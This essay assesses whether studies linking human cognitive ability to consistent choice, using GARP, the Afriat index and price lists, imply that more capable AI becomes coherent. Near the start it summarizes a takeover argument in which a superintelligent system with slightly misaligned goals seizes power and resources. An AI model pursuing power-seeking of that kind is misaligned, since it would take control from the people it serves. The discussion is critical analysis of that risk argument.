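# What human ability–coherence correlations imply for coherence rising with AI capability

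## What is the inference from people to machines?

In the study of decisions, coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit together as if they served one fixed set of preferences. Economists and psychologists measure it in people by offering them many related choices, usually between gambles for small sums of money, and looking for contradictions. People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability contradict themselves somewhat less. (The tests are reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices, a series of visual pattern puzzles, or the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short questions whose intuitive answers are wrong.)

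AI systems are also becoming more capable, in that they score higher on benchmarks and complete harder tasks. If more capable people contradict themselves less, will more capable machines stop contradicting themselves? Would they then be expected-utility maximizers, agents that choose as if they gave each outcome a fixed numerical value and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average value?

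Some arguments about the dangers of AI assume that more capable machines will be more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, outlines the usual one in a blog post. Developers build machines that are far more intelligent than any person and extremely effective at reaching whatever goal they have. If that goal differs even slightly from what humans value, the result is disaster, because seizing power and resources helps with almost any goal. Sohl-Dickstein points out that this argument also assumes a superintelligent machine will be "supercoherent", meaning much more consistent in what it pursues than any human or human institution. Sohl-Dickstein doubts this, suspects that smarter agents are if anything less coherent, and expects the failures of incoherent machines to look more like industrial accidents than like a takeover.

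Theory alone does not settle whether AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable. According to a well-known argument, incoherent agents can be exploited. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts concludes from this argument that advanced AI faces some pressure to become coherent, but that the strength of the pressure is unknown and coherence is not guaranteed. Evidence from people therefore looks like a natural source to use next, because people vary in ability and researchers have recorded many of their choices.

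### What the axioms require

The standard of perfect coherence comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. An axiom, in this setting, is a consistency condition on those preferences, and there are four:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries P and Q, the agent prefers P, prefers Q, or is indifferent between them.
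- Transitivity: an agent that likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, likes P at least as much as R.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some gamble between P and R, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of yielding P, is exactly as good to the agent as Q.
- Independence: an agent that likes P at least as much as Q also likes "P with probability p, otherwise R" at least as much as "Q with probability p, otherwise R", whatever R and p may be.

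According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, each outcome x can be assigned a number u(x), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where the x's are the lottery's outcomes and the p's are their probabilities. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by such a sum meets the four conditions.

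For example, suppose someone prefers €100 to €40 and €40 to nothing. Let u(€100) be 1 and u(€0) be 0; the scale is arbitrary. By continuity, there is some chance of winning €100 that this person finds exactly as good as a certain €40. If that chance is 60%, then u(€40) is 0.6. Now suppose this person chooses between a 50% chance of €40 and a 25% chance of €100. By independence, we can replace the €40 in the first lottery with the equally good 60% chance of €100. The first lottery is therefore as good as a 30% chance of €100 (half of 60%). Since 30% beats 25%, a coherent person with these preferences must choose the first lottery.

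That lottery pays €20 on average and the other pays €25, so a person can maximize expected utility without maximizing expected money. The function u already accounts for caution about risk. The theorem implies only that an agent's choices look as if they came from calculating expected utility, whether or not the agent does the calculation, and it doesn't specify what the agent values.

An agent can violate some of these conditions and still be orderly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* describes the results of dropping each one. An agent whose preferences are incomplete may decline to compare two options, and the entry regards decisiveness as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". If continuity is dropped, an agent may care infinitely more about one thing than another. Dropping independence has led to several well-developed theories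 of how people actually treat risk, including prospect theory. "More coherent" can therefore mean different things, depending on which axioms an experiment tests.

### Three measures of choice consistency

Choice consistency is a measure of how far someone's choices in an experiment obey given axioms. The simplest way to measure it is with a price list, where each row offers a choice between the same certain sum, say €40, and a gamble on €100. The chance of winning rises from 10% in the first row to 20%, then 30%, and so on up to certainty. The person in the example above would take the €40 in the early rows and switch to the gamble at around 60%. Someone else might switch at 45% or 80%, and any single switching point counts as consistent. But a person who takes the gamble at 50%, goes back to the €40 at 60%, and takes the gamble again at 70% is inconsistent. Their choices imply that the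 50% gamble is at least as good as €40 and that €40 is at least as good as the 60% gamble, so by transitivity a 50% chance of €100 is at least as good as a 60% chance. Researchers record either whether each person switches more than once or how many times they do. This measure is coarse, because someone who switches only once counts as consistent even if they picked the row blindly.

A richer test has people spend a budget. In the version used in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019), a participant sees a sloping line on a screen. Each point on the line is a way to divide tokens between two accounts, X and Y, and a fair coin flip determines which account pays out. The point (11, 72), for instance, gives a 50% chance of 11 tokens and a 50% chance of 72. The slope of the line sets the relative price of tokens in the two accounts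 and changes from trial to trial.

In the analysis, picking one bundle when another was affordable reveals that the chooser likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have left money over, the choice reveals that they like the first strictly more. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of these comparisons in which at least one is strict. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when it could have been produced by a continuous utility function that always rises with more tokens.

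Here is a violation. On one screen, tokens in X cost 1 and tokens in Y cost 2, and a participant with 100 to spend buys 20 of X and 40 of Y. On another screen the prices are swapped, and the participant buys 40 of X and 20 of Y. On each screen, the bundle chosen on the other screen would have cost only 80. The participant has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which no utility function can represent.

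Almost everyone makes an inconsistent choice somewhere in a long series, so a pass-or-fail result is not very informative. Afriat's efficiency index (the critical cost efficiency index) measures how serious the inconsistency is. It is the largest fraction to which one can shrink all the budgets together and have the contradictions disappear. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and the score in the example is 0.80. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual interpretation, which is that a person with a score of 0.80 wastes as much as a fifth of their money through error.

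None of the 33 participants in Kurtz-David and colleagues' study, who each made up to 108 choices inside a brain scanner, satisfied GARP. Yet the median participant scored about 0.96 on the Afriat index, compared with about 0.48 for the median of 25,000 simulated choosers picking points at random. People in these experiments are therefore inconsistent, but their choices are far from random. The index also seems to measure something relevant outside the laboratory. Choi, Kariv and colleagues found in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2011) that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after controlling for income, education and family structure.

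Economists disagree about how far to rely on the Afriat index. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, shows that an agent with less stable preferences can score better than one with more stable preferences, and questions whether the index measures wasted income. Murphy and Banerjee (2015), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, identify conditions under which choices that violate the axioms still score a perfect 1. Dembo and colleagues still use the index, partly because they know of no other that is feasible to compute for both general utility maximization and stricter theories. A correlation between ability and the index is informative, but only about coherence as this index measures it.

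The rate of cycles is easier to state and works for any options, including ones with no price. A cycle is a set of choices in which someone takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. The experimenter presents every pair from a list of options and calculates the share of triples that form a cycle. Ten options make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Each triple can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so someone who chooses by coin flip produces cycles in about a quarter of triples.

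A cycle across three choices is not necessarily a defect, because the choices happen one after another and the axioms concern preferences at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people change their minds, so a preference on Tuesday that conflicts with one on Monday is no evidence of a contradictory ranking on either day. It also reports that later work has challenged the older view that experiments had shown violations of transitivity to be common.

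### What GARP leaves out

A perfect Afriat score means that a person's choices satisfy GARP, so some utility function over bundles fits them. It doesn't establish that the person maximizes expected utility, because GARP does not test independence, the axiom that gives expected utility its particular form.

The person who found €40 as good as a 60% chance of €100 will prefer a certain €40 to a 50% chance of €100. If each option is instead given only one time in ten, with nothing otherwise, the choice is between a 10% chance of €40 and a 5% chance of €100. Independence requires the person to still prefer the €40 option, but in experiments people often switch to the €100 option. This reversal is related to the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A person who switches can still rank all four lotteries from best to worst, so a test that checks for cycles in preferences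 will not detect the violation of independence.

GARP can also miss violations of dominance, which are a more basic failure. Suppose a participant in the coin-flip task puts every token into account X, whatever the prices. Those choices perfectly fit a wish for as many X tokens as possible, so their Afriat score is 1. But each account is equally likely to pay, so whenever X is more expensive, the participant could have had the same 50% chance of a larger prize by buying Y. A participant violates dominance by choosing one option when another offers chances at least as good at every level of payout, and better at some. No expected-utility maximizer who wants more money would do this.

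Dembo and colleagues measured how much each of these omissions matters. They gave each participant 50 budgets to divide among three equally likely accounts and computed three versions of the Afriat index: one for having any utility function at all, one for having a utility function that respects dominance, and one for maximizing expected utility. On the first version, 63.1 percent of participants scored above 0.95. Only 28.0 percent did when the function had to respect dominance, and 16.1 percent did for expected utility. Most of the fall comes from requiring dominance, and a smaller part from adding independence. This somewhat weakens the view that departures from expected utility reflect an unusual but settled taste in risks, because Dembo and colleagues regard violations of dominance as mistakes whatever a person's attitude to risk.

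The gap appears in larger samples too. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023) reanalyzed three experiments in which 3,724 participants each made 25 budget choices. Five participants fitted expected utility with risk aversion exactly. The economists also built a measure of distance from expected utility, based on how far prices or beliefs would have to be distorted to make the choices fit. Among people with a perfect Afriat score, this distance varied as much as it did in the whole sample. Across the three experiments, its correlation with the Afriat index was only between −0.12 and −0.35 (negative because a larger distance means less consistency). So if abler people score higher on one of these measures, we can infer rather little about how they score on the other.

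### The inference in five premises

The argument from people to machines usually goes by in a single step. Written out, it needs five premises.

1. In people, cognitive ability and coherence go together. This is a claim about a correlation, and its force depends on how large the correlation is and on which measure of coherence it uses.
2. Ability causes the coherence. Abler participants may also have more schooling, more practice with money and percentages, or more patience with a tedious task, and any of these could produce the same correlation without ability doing the work.
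3. The effect continues beyond the human range. Researchers observe it only among people. A trend that rises across that range could level off above it, and it could level off well short of expected-utility maximization.
4. The same mechanism operates in machines. Capability, meaning an AI system's performance on benchmarks or tasks, need not lie on one scale with human cognitive ability. If abler people are more consistent because they attend better or tire less, a machine that never tires gains nothing by that route, and it may have sources of inconsistency that people lack.
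5. The tests measure the coherence of goals. The worry about AI concerns a system that pursues one aim across many situations over a long time. A budget task measures whether someone's token purchases fit together. A participant can fail it by misjudging a price, with no confusion at all about what they want. And a computer program of a few lines that always buys equal numbers of tokens in both accounts would satisfy GARP perfectly, though nobody would credit it with a coherent set of goals.

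The inference needs all five premises to be true, so it can be weak even if each one is fairly likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

That figure would be the chance that the argument works, not the chance that its conclusion is true. If human consistency depends on something with no counterpart in a computer, the human correlation is no guide to machines. Machines might still become coherent for another reason, such as developers training them to be consistent. Rejecting the inference therefore removes one reason to expect coherent machines without giving any reason to expect incoherent ones.

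## How strong is the link between ability and consistent choice in people?

The first premise is that ability and coherence are correlated in people. In *Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency*, Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues (2024) estimated the strength of this correlation in a broad group of 2,332 Danish adults aged 18 to 80. The data come from a 2008 online experiment that invited randomly selected people by letter.

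Each adult worked through a price list of ten choices between gambles. The two prizes in a gamble were always equally likely and only the amounts changed, because people who are weak with numbers struggle when the probabilities vary. Participants also had ten minutes for 20 matrix puzzles and answered the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test. The economists classed the 14.6 percent of adults who switched more than once as inconsistent.

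Among people of the same age and sex, a matrices score one standard deviation higher went with a 4.6-point lower chance of being inconsistent. Age and sex alone explained 2.8 percent of the variation in who was inconsistent, and adding the matrices score raised this to 4.2 percent. We can turn that rise into a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains once age and sex are held fixed. Divide the extra variance explained by the variance that age and sex had left unexplained, and take the square root:

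r = √[(0.042 − 0.028) / (1 − 0.028)] ≈ 0.12

On this scale 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (The sign is negative if we count inconsistency and positive if we count consistency. The correlations below are all stated as links with consistency.)

Suppose we know only that Anna scored one standard deviation above the average on the matrices test and Bent one below. This is a wide gap, since only about one person in six scores as high as Anna. On the Danish estimates, Anna has about a 10 percent chance of being inconsistent and Bent about 19 percent. Roughly three times in four, they would be classified the same way, nearly always as consistent. When they differed, Bent would be the inconsistent one about two times in three. The scores therefore help predict averages over many people, but they are of very little use for predicting which of two people will contradict themselves.

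The Cognitive Reflection Test predicted consistency slightly better. Scoring one standard deviation higher on it was associated with 5.6 points less inconsistency, a partial correlation of about 0.16 by the same conversion. Both tests, age and sex together explained only 5.8 percent of the variance in inconsistency. The two tests correlated at just 0.30, so it matters which one a study uses to measure ability.

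Willadsen and colleagues found much the same in 686 Danish schoolchildren, most of them aged 9 to 16. The children were less consistent than the adults. About 24 percent switched more than once on a list of gambles, and 20 percent did so on a list of choices between money today and money in four weeks. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a shorter matrices test was associated with 6.9 percentage points less inconsistency on the first list and 5.9 on the second. These differences are bigger than those among adults, but the children also had more inconsistency to reduce. The partial correlations are about 0.15 and 0.14.

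Other price-list studies give somewhat higher figures. Burks and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of about 0.22 between IQ and switching only once, according to Choi and colleagues. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) cites a correlation of 0.21 among 672 students in Zurich, of whom only 5.7 percent switched more than once.

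Mechera‑Ostrovsky and colleagues also have indirect evidence that the link is real. Researchers had long disagreed about whether abler people take more risks or fewer. One kind of test is a list of 20 choices between a 50% chance of $300 and a sure amount, which rises from nothing in the first row to $190 in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the gamble in the first 15 rows. Someone who flips a coin in every row takes it in about ten, and so looks cautious. If less able people choose at random more often, they will look risk-averse on this list, and risk-loving on a list where the gamble has the higher average payoff in fewer than half the rows. Andersson and colleagues found this pattern in 2016 when they gave people both kinds of list. Across 30 studies, the meta-analysis found no credible association between ability and risk aversion, and the balance of rows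 in the lists accounted for the apparent associations. This supports the idea that ability goes with fewer errors and not with a different taste for risk. We can't infer how many fewer, because the meta-analysis pooled correlations of ability with risk aversion, not with error rates.

### Becoming consistent without feedback

A price list can reveal only one kind of contradiction. The experiment in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) tests most of the axioms at once. It used seven lotteries, each with three possible prizes, arranged into 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries. The 308 participants, in university laboratories in St Andrews and Bonn, saw every menu five times and never learned the outcome of any choice. They could also decline to choose, at a cost of 50 pence or cents if that menu later came up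 for payment, so nobody had to invent a preference between lotteries they couldn't compare.

In the first round of 15 menus, 34 percent of participants chose in line with a single strict ranking of the lotteries, which here means having some utility function. By the fifth round, 57.5 percent did. The share whose choices also fitted expected utility rose from 24 to 40 percent. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe both shares as nearly doubling, although the increase is closer to two-thirds. The share who violated transitivity at least once fell from 25 to 12 percent, while violations of independence fell only from 32 to 25 percent, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.06). Participants' time per decision also fell, from about 21 seconds to 8.

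Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants look far more coherent than the people who divided budgets between accounts for Dembo and colleagues. Only 7 percent chose a dominated lottery in the first round and 3 percent in the last. Dohmen and Gerasimou attribute the difference mainly to how the problems were presented. Their test is also shorter, and 15 menus leave less room for contradiction than a long series of budgets. Over all 75 decisions, and allowing for indifference between some lotteries, the choices of 26 percent of participants fitted a utility function and those of 17 percent fitted expected utility.

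After the choices, participants took a 16-question ability test with four questions each on verbal reasoning, letter and number series, mental rotation and matrices. Test scores had a correlation of 0.12 with overall consistency, measured by how few choices would have to change for the whole set to fit a utility function. For verbal reasoning alone, the correlation was 0.17. For matrices alone, it was only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance, although a matrices test did predict consistency in Denmark. The two results may not conflict, because four questions are a poor measure of matrix reasoning and university participants probably differ less in ability than a national sample does.

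Dohmen and Gerasimou then compared those who learned with those who didn't. Of the 195 participants whose choices did not fit a utility function either in the first round or over the whole experiment, 78 made choices that fit one by the last round. These learners had answered 63 percent of the ability questions correctly, and the other 117 participants had answered 58 percent correctly. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.036) but amounts to less than one question out of 16. For learning to maximize expected utility, the gap on the whole test was smaller and not significant (p = 0.18). Dohmen and Gerasimou call this part of their analysis exploratory. Of its 32 comparisons between groups, seven pass the usual 5 percent threshold, while one or two would be expected to pass by chance. The comparisons overlap heavily, though, so these seven results are weaker support than seven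 independent ones would be.

In a regression that included both ability and repetition, each additional correct answer on the four verbal questions went with about a 12-percentage-point higher chance of fitting a utility function in a given round. Being in the fifth round rather than the first went with an increase of about 25 points. An hour with the same lotteries, without any instruction, therefore made about as much difference as two extra correct answers. Nobody's cognitive ability rises that much in an hour, so much of the variation in coherence must have some other source.

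### The budget task in a Dutch household panel

Choi and colleagues ran the budget task on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices, and the average score on the Afriat index was 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though its 50 budgets made it a stricter test.

Among the 467 Dutch participants with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, those scores correlated with the Afriat index at 0.193. Choi and colleagues left out the panel's brief matrices test because the answers hardly varied. Their estimates for wealth imply that one standard deviation on the index is about 0.13. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the reflection test therefore goes with an index about 0.025 higher, the difference between wasting 12 percent of one's budget and wasting 9.5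 percent. That is about the same as the gap between people with low and high education (2.6 percentage points) and half the gap between old and young (5.1 points).

All of these studies look for contradictions within one task, while *Cognitive ability affects the coherence between preference estimates* looks at agreement between tasks. Researchers have several tools for measuring how willing someone is to take a risk or wait for a reward, and results from different tools usually correlate poorly. In this study, they agreed better among people of higher cognitive ability. Agreement between tools is closer to the kind of coherence that matters for the argument about AI, because an agent with one fixed set of preferences should show the same preferences whichever tool measures them.

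The paper offers two explanations. Less able people may use simpler strategies in these tasks, and people may differ in what they understand by risk. When the researchers replaced the textbook definition of risk with each respondent's own, the tools' results agreed more closely. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent incoherence comes from researchers misreading people who are consistent under their own definition of risk.

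### Is the link really modest?

The correlations so far run from 0.12 to 0.22. Squaring them shows that ability and consistency share about 1 to 5 percent of their variation. If both follow bell curves, the abler of two randomly chosen people would be the more consistent one 54 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.12 and 57 percent at 0.22, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

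These figures may be too low for two reasons. The simpler one is that price-list studies often sort people into two classes, which loses information. If consistency is a matter of degree and follows a bell curve, a standard conversion raises the Danish 0.12 to about 0.19, almost exactly the Dutch figure. The Zurich figure would rise to about 0.4 if that study also used two classes, but it would then depend on fewer than 40 inconsistent students.

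The other reason is measurement error. A person's score on any test varies from one day to the next, and this random variation weakens the correlation between two tests even when the underlying traits are closely related. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice. If we know the reliability of both tests, we can estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

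corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the ability test × reliability of the consistency measure)

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, supply the figure for consistency. Their participants divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend, at exchange rates that changed from trial to trial, and 97 of them did so again about five months later. The retest reliability of the Afriat index was 0.511. For the Cognitive Reflection Test, Willadsen and colleagues cite a retest reliability of 0.806. Putting these together with the Dutch correlation gives

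0.193 / √(0.806 × 0.511) = 0.193 / 0.642 ≈ 0.30

This is only an illustration, because the three numbers come from three different groups of people, and the participants in the retest shared money rather than choosing gambles. The reliability is also uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.65, which would put the corrected correlation between 0.27 and 0.37.

Nitsch and colleagues also reanalyzed the Dutch data, which allows a rough check. They scored two halves of each person's choices separately and got a reliability of 0.503. A full-length test is more reliable than half of one, and the usual adjustment for length raises the figure to 0.67, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.26. A correlation of 0.30 means that ability and consistency share 9 percent of their variation, and that the abler of two people is the more consistent one about 60 percent of the time.

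The correction can also overestimate the link, because it assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If some participants are tired or bored and take both tests in one sitting, both of their scores drop together, and the raw correlation is too high even before the correction enlarges it. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants took both tests in one session.

Nitsch and colleagues think the reliability is so low mainly because people differ little in how consistent they are. Careless slips seem to matter less, since letting participants revise some of their choices, which should have removed slips, improved neither consistency nor reliability. Repeated scores from the same person were also fairly close together as long as the task had at least 20 trials. But most people scored high, so even small fluctuations were large relative to the differences between them. The average of the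 whole group predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as that person's own previous score did.

The corrected correlation of 0.30 describes how people are ordered within a narrow band, most of it near the top of the scale. The least and most able people could still differ very little in how much money they waste.

Consistency may also not be one trait. Nitsch and colleagues presented the same sharing problem as a diagram, as a slider and as a short menu of bundles. In their larger study, agreement between scores from the three versions was only about 0.4. Choi and colleagues compared the Afriat index for 624 of their Dutch participants with an estimate of how often each person chose at random in a separate price-list experiment. The two measures correlated at 0.178, slightly less than the index did with the Cognitive Reflection Test.

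The strongest evidence against calling the link modest comes from the economist Tomáš Jagelka, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Are Economists’ Preferences Psychologists’ Personality Traits?* (2024). He explains up to 60 percent of the variation in people's average risk and time preferences and in their capacity to choose consistently. Sixty percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, far above any other correlation reported here.

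But the two kinds of figure measure different things. Jagelka's predictors include three personality traits as well as cognitive ability, and the percentage covers tastes as well as consistency. "Up to" also means that it is the highest of several results. The percentage describes quantities that a statistical model infers from many choices after separating out random variation, whereas the other studies correlate raw scores. Still, Jagelka attributes decision mistakes to cognitive skill and differences in preferred outcomes to personality, which agrees with the meta-analysis on risk. If the model is right, ability may explain a good deal of whatever lasting differences in consistency exist.

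The link between test scores and measured consistency therefore seems modest, and the link between the underlying traits probably is too. I would guess a correlation of about 0.3 for the traits. I doubt it is near zero, because the association appears in children and adults, in several countries and on several measures.

### Does ability cause the consistency?

None of these studies varied anyone's ability, so other factors, such as education, could also explain the link. The Danish analysis controlled for age and sex but not schooling, and in the Netherlands better-educated people were more consistent. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's study, students of mathematics or computer science were about 22 percentage points more likely than humanities students with the same ability scores to fit a utility function in a given round. They may have had more practice with numbers and probabilities, or people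 who like that sort of problem may choose those subjects. Controlling for education wouldn't settle the matter, because abler people tend to stay in school longer, which makes some of schooling's effect an indirect effect of ability. Randomly assigning schooling, as economists have done in Malawi, is a better way to isolate its effect.

Attention is harder to separate from ability. Willadsen and colleagues compared the price list with a game in which each participant decides how much money to contribute to a common pot. Participants who had switched more than once on the list were more likely to misunderstand how to earn the most for themselves in the game and to contribute in a way that fitted no recognizable strategy. They also tended to be inconsistent again in a second wave of the study. Some people may have trouble following any kind of instructions, which is close to having lower ability,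 while others may just not have read carefully.

Differences in effort could produce the same pattern even if ability had no effect. The Danish adults took part online, and anyone who clicked through the screens just to get paid would have done badly on the puzzles and contradicted themselves on the price list. To prevent this, Dohmen and Gerasimou announced that nobody could leave in the first hour, so participants gained nothing by rushing. They still found a correlation of 0.12, which suggests that haste is not the whole explanation. Participants with no reason to rush can still get tired, however. In the larger of Nitsch and colleagues' studies, the number of participants who reported being very fatigued rose from 10 to 29 of 148 between the first set of tasks and the second.

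## Can the trend be extended beyond the human range?

The participants in these studies were all human, so their abilities fall close together on a scale that runs from worms to superintelligent machines. A correlation shrinks when it is measured in a group whose members differ little on one of the two quantities, which is called range restriction. For example, entrance test scores often predict grades only weakly among the students a university admits, partly because it has rejected everyone with a low score. The same test would predict grades better if the university admitted every applicant. A weak link between ability and consistency among people is therefore compatible with a strong link over a wider range of minds.

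There is a standard formula for how much stronger the link would be. Suppose consistency rises in a straight line with ability, and people of equal ability still differ from one another by a fixed amount of scatter. If the correlation in the narrow group is r, ability accounts for a share r² of the variance in consistency and scatter for the other 1 − r². Now take a group in which the standard deviation of ability is u times as large. The part that comes from ability grows by a factor of u², while the scatter stays as it was. The total is now u²r² + 1 − r², and the new correlation r′ is the square root of ability's share of that total:

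r′ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

For the Danish adults, r was 0.12. If u is 5, the formula gives 0.60 / 1.16, or about 0.52. If we start from 0.30, the rough estimate for the underlying traits, it gives about 0.84. These are strong correlations. The more capable of two randomly chosen minds would also be more consistent about two times in three at 0.52, and about four times in five at 0.84.

Each extra standard deviation of ability brings the same small gain in consistency in the wider group as in the narrow one. The correlation is higher only because the minds in the wider group lie many standard deviations apart, so the differences in consistency due to ability are much larger than the variation from other sources.

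The formula is fairly safe to apply when both groups are human and take the same test. For example, Dohmen and Gerasimou's correlation of 0.12 came from university participants. If ability varies one and a half times as much in the general population, the correlation there would be about 0.18. Applying the formula to machines is much riskier, because the line has to stay straight and the scatter has to stay constant far beyond the last data point.

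### Three curves through the same data

Among the Danish adults, 14.6 percent were inconsistent, and this share was 4.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation higher on the matrices test. Extended as a straight line, inconsistency reaches zero at 3.2 standard deviations above the mean (14.6 / 4.6), or an IQ of about 148. Beyond that the line gives negative percentages, so the relationship can't stay linear. In the Dutch budget data, the average Afriat score was 0.881 and rose by about 0.025 for each standard deviation on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so a straight line reaches a perfect score of 1 at about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean.

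For percentages, statisticians usually prefer a logistic curve, which flattens out and never quite reaches 0 or 100. If z is the number of standard deviations above the mean and p is the chance of being inconsistent, the logistic curve with the same height and slope at the Danish mean is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = −1.77 − 0.37z

A third possibility is that some inconsistency remains however able the chooser is. If we set this floor at 5 percent, purely for illustration, a curve with the same height and slope at the mean is p = 0.05 + 0.096e^(−0.48z). The three predict the following percentages of inconsistent choosers:

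| Standard deviations from the mean | Straight line | Logistic curve | Curve with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19.2 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| 0 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| +1 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| +2 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| +3 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| +10 | below zero | 0.4 | 5.1 |

About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and in that range the predictions never differ by more than 1.3 points. They diverge near the top, where few people score. If scores follow a bell curve, about 53 of the 2,332 Danish adults scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The straight line predicts about two inconsistent people among those 53, the logistic curve three or four, and the curve with a floor about four. Chance alone produces differences of that size. The Danish data also can't rule out a curve that turns upward again beyond the human range.

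Some evidence suggests that the trend levels off within the human range. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, gave 11 lists of snacks to 31 children aged about 7, 42 children aged about 11, and 55 economics undergraduates. Each list offered three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice, and combinations with more of one always had less of the other. Participants circled their favorite combination on each list and received one of their choices. GARP was satisfied by 26 percent of the 7-year-olds, 62 percent of the 11-year-olds and 65 percent of the undergraduates. Random choices, weighted by how often the participants picked each combination, satisfied it 2 percent of the time.

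The improvement between ages 7 and 11 fits the argument from range restriction, since including much younger children makes a large difference visible. There was almost no further improvement over the next ten years, even though the undergraduates were also a select group in mathematical ability and general intelligence. About a third of them still contradicted themselves. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a more demanding test might show further improvement after age 11. The undergraduates also probably cared less about the snacks. The researchers had mathematics scores for 37 of the 11-year-olds, and these accounted for 1.4 percent of the variance in the number of violations. That is a correlation of about 0.12, but with so few children the true correlation could easily be zero.

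The economists first planned to compare the children with graduate students and faculty in economics. Most of these experts chose all chips or all juice on each list, and later explained that they knew this would guarantee consistent choices. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they liked. Those who didn't use this trick made some contradictory choices. A very capable agent could also score perfectly because it recognizes the test, and its score would then be little evidence of its preferences.

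Neither GARP nor a price list tests all the axioms of expected utility theory, so even a genuine perfect score would not show that an agent maximizes expected utility. If the trend continued to the top of one of these scales, the agents there could still be some way from expected-utility maximization.

### IQ has no unit outside the human population

The formula also needs a value for u, and there is no way to find one for a machine. An IQ score is a rank among people. Test makers give the test to a large sample, set the average score at 100, and count each standard deviation as 15 points. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 percent of the sample, not that they have 30 percent more ability than average.

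An IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²³ would score that high, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. No sample of people could establish what such a score means, so there is no fact about whether a given machine has it. A range of minds "five times as wide as the human one" is also undefined.

Another scale could replace IQ, such as the number of puzzles solved or the length of the tasks a system can complete. But the shape of a trend depends on the scale. If consistency rises in a straight line with some score, it rises in a flattening curve with the square of that score. The difference is small over the short human range, but over a range that includes machines it can determine whether the trend reaches perfect consistency or levels off. The Danish matrices test had only 20 puzzles, so its scale ends at 20.

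### A worm that satisfies GARP

Researchers can test the trend below the human range by studying animals. If consistency kept falling with ability, very simple animals should constantly make contradictory choices. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested this on an animal with 302 neurons.

The researchers used two kinds of bacteria as the goods. Worms grow faster on one kind, so it counts as the better food. A small clamp held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid, each carrying one food, and the worm's head could swing freely between them. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes counted these contractions, or pumps. Each pump could be spent on only one food, so pumps worked like money. To raise the price of a food, the researchers diluted it. At half the density, a worm needs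 twice as many pumps to swallow the same number of bacteria.

Each of 203 worms fed for 12 minutes at one of seven combinations of prices. About half had spent the previous day on a plate with both foods, and the rest on ordinary laboratory food. Much like shoppers, the worms took a larger share of the better food as its relative price fell, and they fed mostly on the worse food when the better one was dilute enough. Katzen and colleagues averaged the worms' choices at each combination of prices and found no GARP violations among the seven averages in either group. A utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted the averages well.

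The worm experiment can't give a percentage of consistent worms to compare with the children's 26 percent, because each worm faced only one budget and so could not contradict itself. The test was also very easy, since random choices on the seven budgets would satisfy GARP 87 percent of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to the averages and used it to predict what worms would do on the 11 budgets from the children's experiment, which random choices pass only 6 percent of the time in their simulations. The predicted chance that the worms would pass was at least 98 percent.

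That looks far better than the 65 percent of undergraduates who passed, but the undergraduates' figure counts individuals who made 11 actual choices, while the worms' figure is a prediction about group averages. The simulations included only the random variation expected in an average over many worms, and a single worm making 11 choices would probably vary more. Averaging would have made the 7-year-olds look more consistent too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that worms are more consistent than students.

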